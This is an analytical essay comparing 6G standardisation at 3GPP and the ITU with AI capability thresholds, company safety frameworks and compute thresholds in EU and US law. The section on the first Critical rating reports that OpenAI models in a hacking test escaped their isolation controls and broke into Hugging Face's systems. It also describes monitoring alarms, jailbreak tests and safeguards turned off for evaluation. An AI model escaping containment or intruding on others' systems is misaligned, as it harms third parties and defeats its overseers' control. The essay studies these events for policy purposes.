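A manufacturer can update a phone's software after selling it, but not the circuits in its chip, so 3GPP tried to settle the choices that affect hardware before the others. Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions* explains that the companies identified these choices before the study began and aimed to settle them by June 2026. The choices included the shape of the radio signal, how it carries data, the codes that correct transmission errors, and the width of the channels.

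Channel width shows why the order matters. 5G uses channels of up to 100 megahertz in the middle frequencies, while 6G will allow up to 400 megahertz in new spectrum around 7 gigahertz. A phone's radio components and processor must handle a signal that wide. A designer who guessed 200 megahertz could end up with a chip too slow for the best networks, and one who guessed 800 would have wasted money and battery life on capacity nobody could use.

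Montojo, Qualcomm's vice president for technical standards, expects the direction of most features to become firm during 2027 and 2028, and device requirements to continue settling into 2029. Ericsson expects the first commercial systems in 2030. Companies have to start designing before the text is final, so they must decide how much to risk on a draft. Each freeze reduces that risk and prevents a company that is late with its own chip from asking for a new feature that would make its competitors' chips obsolete.

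The companies still disagree about how much new hardware 6G should need. Operators want to use software to upgrade the equipment they already own. Montojo accepts this for existing frequency bands but argues that the full benefits will require new hardware, which Qualcomm sells. For example, an addition to the error-correcting codes would let chips decode very fast data with smaller circuits, but current systems weren't built to support it.

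### Rivals behind one proposal

The working party adopted its 20 requirements after the main manufacturers submitted a joint position. That paper, ITU's *Technical performance requirements for IMT-2030* (2026), is dated 21 January and came from Apple, Ericsson, Huawei (through its Swedish subsidiary), InterDigital, Nokia, Qualcomm, Samsung and ZTE. On 22 January the governments of the United States, South Africa and Sweden submitted their own proposed edits to the ITU's draft (2026). The working party's finished version is dated 13 February.

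The eight companies compete, and some have fought long patent cases against one another, but they all help to write 3GPP's design, so they share a strong interest in requirements that it can meet. Lee, who works for Samsung, chairs the ITU group that coordinates the timetable and the rules for submissions. The companies therefore have a large part in setting the "entrance exam", as he calls it, that they will sit. This does limited damage with phones, since customers can keep their 5G handsets if 6G is disappointing.

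Their cooperation also rests on earlier compromises. In 2016 companies disagreed over which error-correcting codes to use for 5G. Huawei championed polar codes, while Qualcomm and many others preferred LDPC codes. 3GPP chose LDPC for the data that users send and receive, and polar codes for the control signals that manage the connection. In 2025 the engineers decided to keep this division for 6G. Both camps had built chips around it by then, and reopening the argument would have put everyone's investment at risk.

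### Huawei and the export rules

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List, a register of organisations that Americans may not supply with certain goods, software or technology without a licence. "Technology" includes technical information, so an American engineer who explained a design to one from Huawei could be exporting it, even if both were in a meeting room in Europe.

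The rules did not restrict published information, and 3GPP puts its members' contributions on a public website. But engineers usually reach compromises by talking in corridors, trying out unfinished drafts and explaining why a competitor's proposal would fail, and it was unclear whether the rules allowed these exchanges. Within days the department issued a temporary licence that covered work on 5G standards, but it dropped that part in August, leaving companies to interpret a general advisory opinion.

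Many companies' lawyers chose caution, and Reuters reported in May 2020 that engineers at some American technology companies had stopped engaging with Huawei on standards. Huawei could stay in 3GPP because it was a member through standards bodies outside the United States. The restrictions had given it a stronger voice in some meetings, roughly the opposite of what Washington wanted.

3GPP's rules put absent companies at a disadvantage. The group can reach consensus without hearing from them, and under the current rules a member that misses three face-to-face meetings in a row loses its vote. A design adopted in a company's absence may depend on a competitor's patents and suit the competitor's chips. After the freeze, the absent company must still follow that design if it wants to sell phones.

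In June 2020 the Commerce Department allowed American companies to share technology with Huawei without a licence if the purpose was to develop or revise a standard in a recognised standards organisation. The exemption covered only the less sensitive categories of technology. It did not let companies sell chips to Huawei, and private discussions about a joint product still fell under the ordinary rules.

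The exemption did not apply to other Chinese organisations on the Entity List that were active in standards. It also left out software and some encryption, although a mobile standard has to specify how phones encrypt calls. In September 2022 the department extended the exemption to every organisation on the list and to software and certain encryption technology, provided that the participants intended to publish the resulting standard.

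That condition explains much of why Washington judged that keeping American engineers away was worse than letting them work with Huawei's. Huawei could eventually read the finished standard whatever the United States did, so keeping the engineers away protected few secrets, and it reduced their employers' influence over a system that American networks would also use. Engineers do learn things from one another that never appear in a specification, as critics of the exemptions can point out, but Huawei could learn much the same from European, Japanese and South Korean engineers, whose governments had not told them to keep quiet.

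American officials could apply this reasoning to a shared vocabulary for AI thresholds, which would be public anyway, but not to a shared test of hacking ability, whose tasks would have to stay secret.

### Chinese influence and bloc voting

The Chinese government can influence 3GPP through the country's main mobile operators, which it owns, and through government research institutes, which also send engineers. Chinese companies can also come under public pressure. In 2018 Chinese internet users accused the computer maker Lenovo of betraying its country because it had at first supported LDPC in the dispute over 5G codes. Lenovo's founder publicly defended the company, and Huawei confirmed that Lenovo had backed polar codes in the later round.

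The episode can be read as evidence for or against bloc voting by Chinese companies. It shows that a Chinese company could expect trouble at home for siding with Qualcomm, which would encourage bloc voting. But it also shows that Chinese companies did not automatically vote together, since Lenovo at first judged the question differently from Huawei.

3GPP has since changed its rules in ways that suggest its members were worried about concentrated power. Each member has one vote, but a large company can have many subsidiaries that are also members. 3GPP introduced limits on the votes of corporate groups in February 2024. The current rules allow companies under common ownership no more than 16 votes in total, and no more than eight through any one of the seven standards bodies.

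The cap applies to companies from every country, but 16 votes is still a lot for one company. The cap also doesn't prevent separate companies from the same country from voting the same way. With a 71 percent threshold, a national bloc with 30 percent of the votes could stop a proposal, but it would find it very hard to pass a design that most other companies opposed.

Holding a chair may bring more influence than holding votes. A chair decides whether to declare a working agreement or hold a ballot and, when there are two options, which one the group votes on first. In 2025, 3GPP added rules to spread leadership posts more widely. Companies that nominate candidates must declare which standards body they belong to, based on where they are headquartered. Companies from one body can normally hold no more than two of a working group's three leadership posts, and after holding two for four years,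 they can hold only one for the next four.

American companies are well represented in 3GPP's leadership. *3GPP Release 20* (Jain and Chen, 2026) identifies Puneet Jain of Intel as chair of the group for the overall system, and Wanshi Chen, now at Apple, as chair of the radio group from 2021 to 2025. The rules require chairs to be impartial, and members can complain to the oversight committee if they think a chair is not. The presence of Americans in these posts does not rule out Chinese influence at lower levels, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that China controls 3GPP.

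The American government also takes part in 3GPP through the First Responder Network Authority, which oversees a national network for emergency services. Congress directed the agency to represent public safety there. Lipford, one of its engineers, reports that the agency was behind five new sets of conformance tests approved in 2026. It has also followed work on a feature that lets authorised staff listen in on an incident without the user doing anything, for example when hostages cannot safely speak to the police. Engineers from other countries help to write such features because the agency argues for them in the usual way, by submitting contributions and gathering supporters.

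### Could 6G still split?

So far the companies have kept to a common specification. When 3GPP approved its first study of 6G radio in December 2024, 56 companies signed the proposal, according to Converge Digest's *3GPP Approves 6G Study Item, Advancing Global Standardization Efforts*. Governments have been more inclined to form blocs. In February 2024 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, published shared principles for 6G without China. But the principles called for global, interoperable standards, and the partners' companies continued to write standards with Huawei and ZTE.

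6G could still split at the ITU, where any member may submit its own design. IEEE ComSoc warns that a package of several designs could put incompatible technologies under one name, as happened with 3G. Regions could also choose different frequency bands for 6G, which would require manufacturers to build more complicated phones. Governments will negotiate the bands at a conference in Shanghai in October and November 2027.

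A country that wanted a separate 6G would also have to find companies willing to build it. China's experience with TD-SCDMA suggests that this would be difficult even for a country with a huge domestic market. By the ITU's deadline in February 2029, chip designers will have been working from 3GPP's basic choices for more than two years.

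## Capability thresholds set by AI companies

Each leading AI developer writes its own capability thresholds, decides whether its models have crossed them and chooses how to respond. Anthropic published five versions of its safety framework between February and July 2026, whereas the telecom standards body 3GPP takes years to finish a release. In September 2026, OpenAI gave a model its top rating for hacking ability, "Critical", for the first time. It released the model two days after announcing the rating.

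### From company policies to a promise by governments

Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its policy to September 2023. It sorted models into numbered AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model whose abilities passed a threshold needed the next level's safeguards. OpenAI published a trial version of its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

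Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included these three developers and one Chinese firm, Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards. If a company could not keep the risk below that point, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies could take advice from governments, but each would set its own thresholds.

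In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union also promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risks and have proposals ready for the Paris summit. China did not sign. Most of the companies did publish frameworks, but the Paris declaration contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. The ministers in Seoul had no draft thresholds to work from, whereas engineers had already tested rival designs and narrowed the choice to one before ministers signed the GSM agreement in Bonn in 1987.

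The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has tried to bring the definitions closer together. In 2025 it published reports on how to classify severe risks, set thresholds and assess capabilities, and its members agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities and security flaws. The reports help companies write their own thresholds but don't set a common one. Phone certification worked because operators, who held half the power in GCF, could refuse to sell an uncertified phone. The Forum lacks that pressure because its members are the developers themselves.

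Some of these policies now have legal weight. OpenAI (2026) publishes a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. The California law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but lets them define the thresholds.

### Four frameworks on cyberattack

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the set it published in September 2025 has one for cyberattack. The company also uses lower alert thresholds so that staff examine a model more closely before it reaches a critical capability level.

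Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for two grades of chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and for automated research. None of the four covers cyberattacks.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, published a framework for Chinese developers in July 2025. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that developers should treat as intolerable. Developers place a model in a zone by considering what it can do, where it will run and who might misuse it.

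| Framework and level | What ability counts | Compared with what | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes a bottleneck for attackers, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | What limits attackers today | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Tighter security, and protection against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Nobody; the model has to manage it without human help | The same people | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
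| Google DeepMind, Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale | The harm to expect without the model | Google's internal governance bodies | A review of the safety case before release, and tighter security |
| Anthropic | No cyber level among the four thresholds | – | – | Nothing automatic |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, red line | Makes an intolerable attack plausible, given the setting and the likely attackers | A scenario of harm | The developer | Suspension of development or deployment |

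OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, but other frameworks would classify the same model differently. Google DeepMind has one cyber level, which the model would very probably cross. A weaker model that OpenAI would rate only High might cross it too, and both would then carry the same duties. At Anthropic, the model's hacking skill alone would not put it over any of the four thresholds, though the company says it is free to add safeguards or pause whenever it sees fit. Under the Chinese framework, the model could be yellow if only vetted defenders had access and red if anyone could download it. A foreign regulator would therefore learn little from the "Critical" rating without also reading OpenAI's definition.

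The mismatch matters because rival models can be very close in ability. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model succeeded 71.4 percent of the time on the hardest set of hacking tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. OpenAI had been using its High cyber rating since February, but Anthropic had no equivalent rating to give Mythos Preview.

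Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds more similarly for weapons than for automated research, where they differ widely. Both set a threshold at a model that gives serious help with biological or chemical weapons to someone with basic technical training. For automated research, one of Anthropic's tests is whether AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress in AI capabilities. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold is whether a model can produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that for several months. The companies measure progress differently, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a threefold speed-up could meet Anthropic's test and not OpenAI's.

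### How companies have moved the bar

A company can also loosen its thresholds without anyone else's agreement. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote to its third security level, ASL-3. The level had required protection against theft of a model's files, except by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new footnote also exempted theft by sophisticated insiders acting on their own. Eight days later Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 to a model for the first time. Anthropic called the revision minor, and any company would find it hard to stop a skilled employee, but it is awkward for a developer to narrow a requirement just before having to meet it.

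OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but the new version let it consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would publicly announce any such adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The same revision dropped persuasion as a category. The earlier Critical threshold had covered a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own beliefs. OpenAI argued that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this argument entirely unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI.

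Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only with the required safeguards in place. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures unilaterally, because if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. It has promised to stay in line with some of these measures when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

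The revisions went in both directions. Anthropic added a new weapons threshold in March 2025, and since February 2026 it has had to publish reports on the risks of its models. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to ask for outside review of those reports and to approve the reviewers. OpenAI made AI self-improvement a separate category. But both companies' policies now take competitors' behaviour into account, so a weak framework at one firm can become a reason for weaker safeguards at another.

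### The first Critical rating

One critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the Critical threshold for cyberattacks sounded extremely high. OpenAI's models reached that threshold less than a year and a half after the company published the revised framework.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards in a hacking test, escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which was still in development.

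OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the several kinds of evidence behind the company's final decision. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Its training data might have contained some of the answers, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also attacked a well-protected browser and built a chain of exploits that could run commands on a computer if the user just opened a file.

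Other evidence was more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, reports that the model solved 39 percent of hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems without giving a number, so these results could support a decision either way on that condition. However, a model needs to meet only one of the threshold's two conditions.

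### What the rating required

A High rating mainly affects release. A Critical rating also applies during training, because a model that can break into hardened systems might escape the developer's own. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The 2025 framework did not specify those safeguards, so OpenAI had to decide what would be adequate while the model was already in training.

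According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had its largest planned training run on hold in mid-August, and many smaller jobs were waiting for more secure computers, while other training continued. OpenAI required automated monitoring whenever Astra used tools. If an alarm suggested that a model had crossed a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was false. Otherwise, they were expected to pause the work. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covered.

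OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August and declared on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient. Whether it kept its promise to halt depends on when it had "specified" those safeguards, which only OpenAI judges. By contrast, an ITU working party had to persuade governments and rival companies that a 5G candidate met the requirements.

OpenAI released Astra with substantial safeguards. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of tricks for getting forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some tricks still worked, OpenAI added filters and monitored risky accounts more closely. It also limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, adds that the company encrypted saved copies of the model and required an alignment test, which checks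 whether the model behaves as intended, before staff could use it.

### The test in the simulated network

The AI Security Institute published its own evidence on 1 December, almost three months after the release. It had built Zero Energy, a simulation of a fictional company's computer network. The company does sensitive commercial research. In earlier simulations, the institute had planted a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

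GPT-6 Astra solved the cyber test in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in all 12. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for the newer model, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although the institute noted that more time or different prompts might have helped.

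The conditions were easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the network had automatic defences but no security team watching, and that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended. The models had no passwords and no internet connection, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold.

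The institute concluded that the results supported the Critical rating, in particular the condition about carrying out a new end-to-end attack from a general goal. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations. The configuration error weakens this conclusion a little, because an end-to-end attack would normally include getting in from outside. The institute plans to test the two stages separately. But switching off the safeguards was appropriate, since the rating concerns what the model can do and is supposed to determine the safeguards.

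An outside body tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release on 17 November. Such a body can evidently fit a demanding test into a developer's schedule, at least when the developer supplies the model and the test already exists.

### Companies' thresholds or common ones

Companies know their models best. OpenAI could test Astra during training and change its monitoring within days, long before most outsiders had access. Official tests can also go out of date quickly. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last, but the first Astra models it tried solved it every time. The institute now separates the best models mainly by speed and cost. Until 2025, the ITU held EUHT to requirements from 2017, but an AI threshold with hacking tasks that old would be useless.

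Speed is a weaker argument for letting each company choose its own definitions. OpenAI could have discovered what Astra could do without its own definition of "hardened". Companies could agree on a definition and test conditions while still running the first tests and designing the safeguards themselves. Regulators could then compare the results, and a company could not quietly redefine a threshold its model was about to cross. The shared standard would need frequent revision, and the largest developers would have an interest in how strict it was, but both are already true of the company frameworks.

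Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is a problem, as well as defining the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A company under commercial pressure is badly placed to make such a close call alone, even if its staff are honest.

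Anthropic thinks that third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's case for safety is adequate, and that countries should harmonise their standards of evidence. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies described intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

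On 30 November OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each agreed limit. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI would use it alongside other tests. It takes little compute to calculate, but to compare scores, companies would have to use the same text, keep it out of their training data and correct for the different ways their models divide words. A good score would also be little direct evidence of whether a model can break into a network.

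*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass the check. Governments also left this undecided in Seoul two and a half years earlier.

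## Compute thresholds in law

Company frameworks describe dangerous abilities in words, so developers have to judge whether a model has them. Lawmakers have mostly avoided this problem by setting thresholds for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union imposes extra duties above 10^25 operations, and California and New York chose 10^26. These are the only AI tiers that governments have written as numbers. They are about as easy to state as the ITU's minimum data rate for 5G, but phone owners care about the data rate directly, while the number of operations is only an indirect sign of what a model can do.

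### Counting the operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that a developer's chips perform to train a model. A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, as it processes text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. This gives a simple estimate:

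training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the EU's threshold. Doubling the parameters brings the total to 1.8 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend this formula only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token. Their developers can use the guidelines' more general method, which multiplies the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass, so unused parameters add nothing to the count. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion on each token would therefore take about 4.5 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 15 trillion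 tokens, half as many as the dense model with 100 billion parameters. Counting every parameter would give 9 × 10^25, far over the threshold.

Developers can also calculate compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One of the Commission's examples assumes H100 chips, which have a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 of them would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

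The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. With that margin, the true figure for the 100-billion-parameter model could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which would put it over the threshold.

The rules also have to define which operations count. The EU asks developers to count all compute that improved the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score the main model's answers. California also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

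### The thresholds and their duties

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | The Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, send the state risk assessments and incident reports, protect whistleblowers | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general can seek penalties |
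| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | Largely as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |
| US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and test results | The Department of Commerce |

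The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is among the most advanced and therefore poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has reached the threshold or will reach it. Since companies allocate chips well in advance, the notice can be due before training starts.

A developer may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence and carry out the duties while the Commission decides. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission assesses the model's risks without them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, making it subject to the same duties, if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

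Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice or by other adequate means. Under the code, they write a safety and security framework, much like those the leading companies already had. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the framework must also set out who in the company oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is sound.

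These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU kept to this date but postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, for which technical standards were late.

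Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 are exempt until August 2027. The European Commission treats every version a developer builds from one large initial training run as the same model, so the exemption could cover a version released today under a new name, according to the Commission's published answers to questions about the Act.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It imposes most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up with rich backers and few customers could train a very large model under lighter obligations. However, affiliates' revenue also counts, and affiliates may include major investors, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Civil penalties go up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a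 company at the threshold and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

New York's legislature originally wanted to cover models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and in March 2026 she signed a version that closely follows California's law. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

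The threshold of 10^26 operations is still in use, although the federal order that introduced it is no longer in force. President Biden used it in 2023 to decide which developers had to report to the government. California lawmakers then put it in SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later in SB 53. New York took it from SB 53, so developers will be able to reuse much of their paperwork for one state in the other. No standards body was involved. Legislators could copy the number, which would have been harder with a test that required laboratories and secret tasks.

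The EU and the US states use the same unit but set different limits, as governments do with exposure to radio waves. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is subject to the EU's systemic-risk duties but not to either American law.

### Washington and Beijing

No federal law overrides the state thresholds. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies have to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

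Congress has considered several ways to replace the state rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. It would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither draft has become law. The Senate draft would go well beyond SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

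China's 2023 rules on generative AI contain no compute threshold. They apply to services offered to the public in China, and a provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators start from how a company uses a model, regardless of the model's size. An international agreement based on compute would therefore require China to adopt a kind of threshold it doesn't use domestically, though it has the chips and engineers to count operations as easily as other countries can.

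### Why the number appeals to regulators

A developer that knows how many parameters and training tokens it will use can estimate training compute with one multiplication before training begins, so a regulator can have safeguards in place before the model exists. Capability tests come later and can take months to build.

A compute measurement also depends less on the quality of testing, because the number of operations used in training stays the same however hard testers later try to bring out the model's abilities. An auditor could check the developer's figure by estimating it from the model's size and training data, then again from records of chip use. A large gap between the two estimates would need an explanation.

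Outsiders don't yet routinely check developers' claims about compute. In November 2026 several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify those claims, along with reported test results. They complained that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The EU can at least demand a developer's records, but checking the compute of an unwilling rival state would be much harder.

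### Why equal compute does not mean equal ability

Developers keep getting more ability from each operation. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, a model that needed 10^25 operations at the end of 2023 would need only about 4 × 10^23 at the end of 2026. The halving time could plausibly be anywhere from five to 14 months, but even at the slow end, the same performance would take about a sixth of the compute after three years. The EU's count excludes exploratory research into more efficient training, so a developer can use a lot of compute to find a better method and report only the smaller run that follows.

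Distillation widens the gap further. A developer can use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, which can acquire much of the larger model's skill. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which took 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train, generates 5 trillion tokens to train a 20-billion-parameter model. Generating the text takes about 2 × 10^24 operations, and training the smaller model takes 6 × 10^23. The Commission counts both but not the compute used to train the larger model, so the smaller model's total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the threshold.

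The exclusion has a practical basis, since a company that distils someone else's model may not know how much compute went into it, and counting the parent's compute in full could put a very weak student model over the threshold. But the exclusion also lets a developer pass on dangerous skills to a model that the threshold misses. In the findings of SB 53, the California Legislature (2025) anticipated a similar problem, acknowledging that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law.

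Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, makes training compute harder to count. The model has to generate many attempts, which the formula based on training tokens can miss. If the 100-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of practice, the attempts alone add about 2 × 10^24 operations and bring its total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold. A developer that estimated only the initial run would wrongly conclude that it was exempt.

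Even an accurate figure for total training compute would not show how much was used at each stage of training. Compute used to practise cyberattacks may add far more hacking skill than the same amount used to train on web pages. In the EU, a company that modifies another developer's model normally takes on a developer's legal duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, so a small amount of well-chosen training could make a model much more dangerous without triggering those duties.

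A model can also get better results after training by using more compute on each answer. It can reason for longer, try several approaches and check its own work. None of the thresholds counts this extra compute. For example, more time might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol in the AI Security Institute's hacking test without changing its training compute.

### Which way to move the number

Meanwhile, more models are crossing the thresholds as budgets grow. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass that level in the following months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26.

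Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU's threshold "when necessary" for it "to reflect the state of the art" (text from ai-act-law.eu). The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi found in April that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. Companies planning long training runs also have an interest in a stable threshold.

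A single compute threshold can't track both the most advanced models and a fixed level of ability, so it isn't clear whether the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations should go up or down. The Act is aimed at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. As the frontier advances, fewer of the models above the threshold fit that description, which is a reason to raise it. But if the concern is a fixed ability, such as breaking into a company's network unaided, better methods let developers build a model that has it with less compute every year, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

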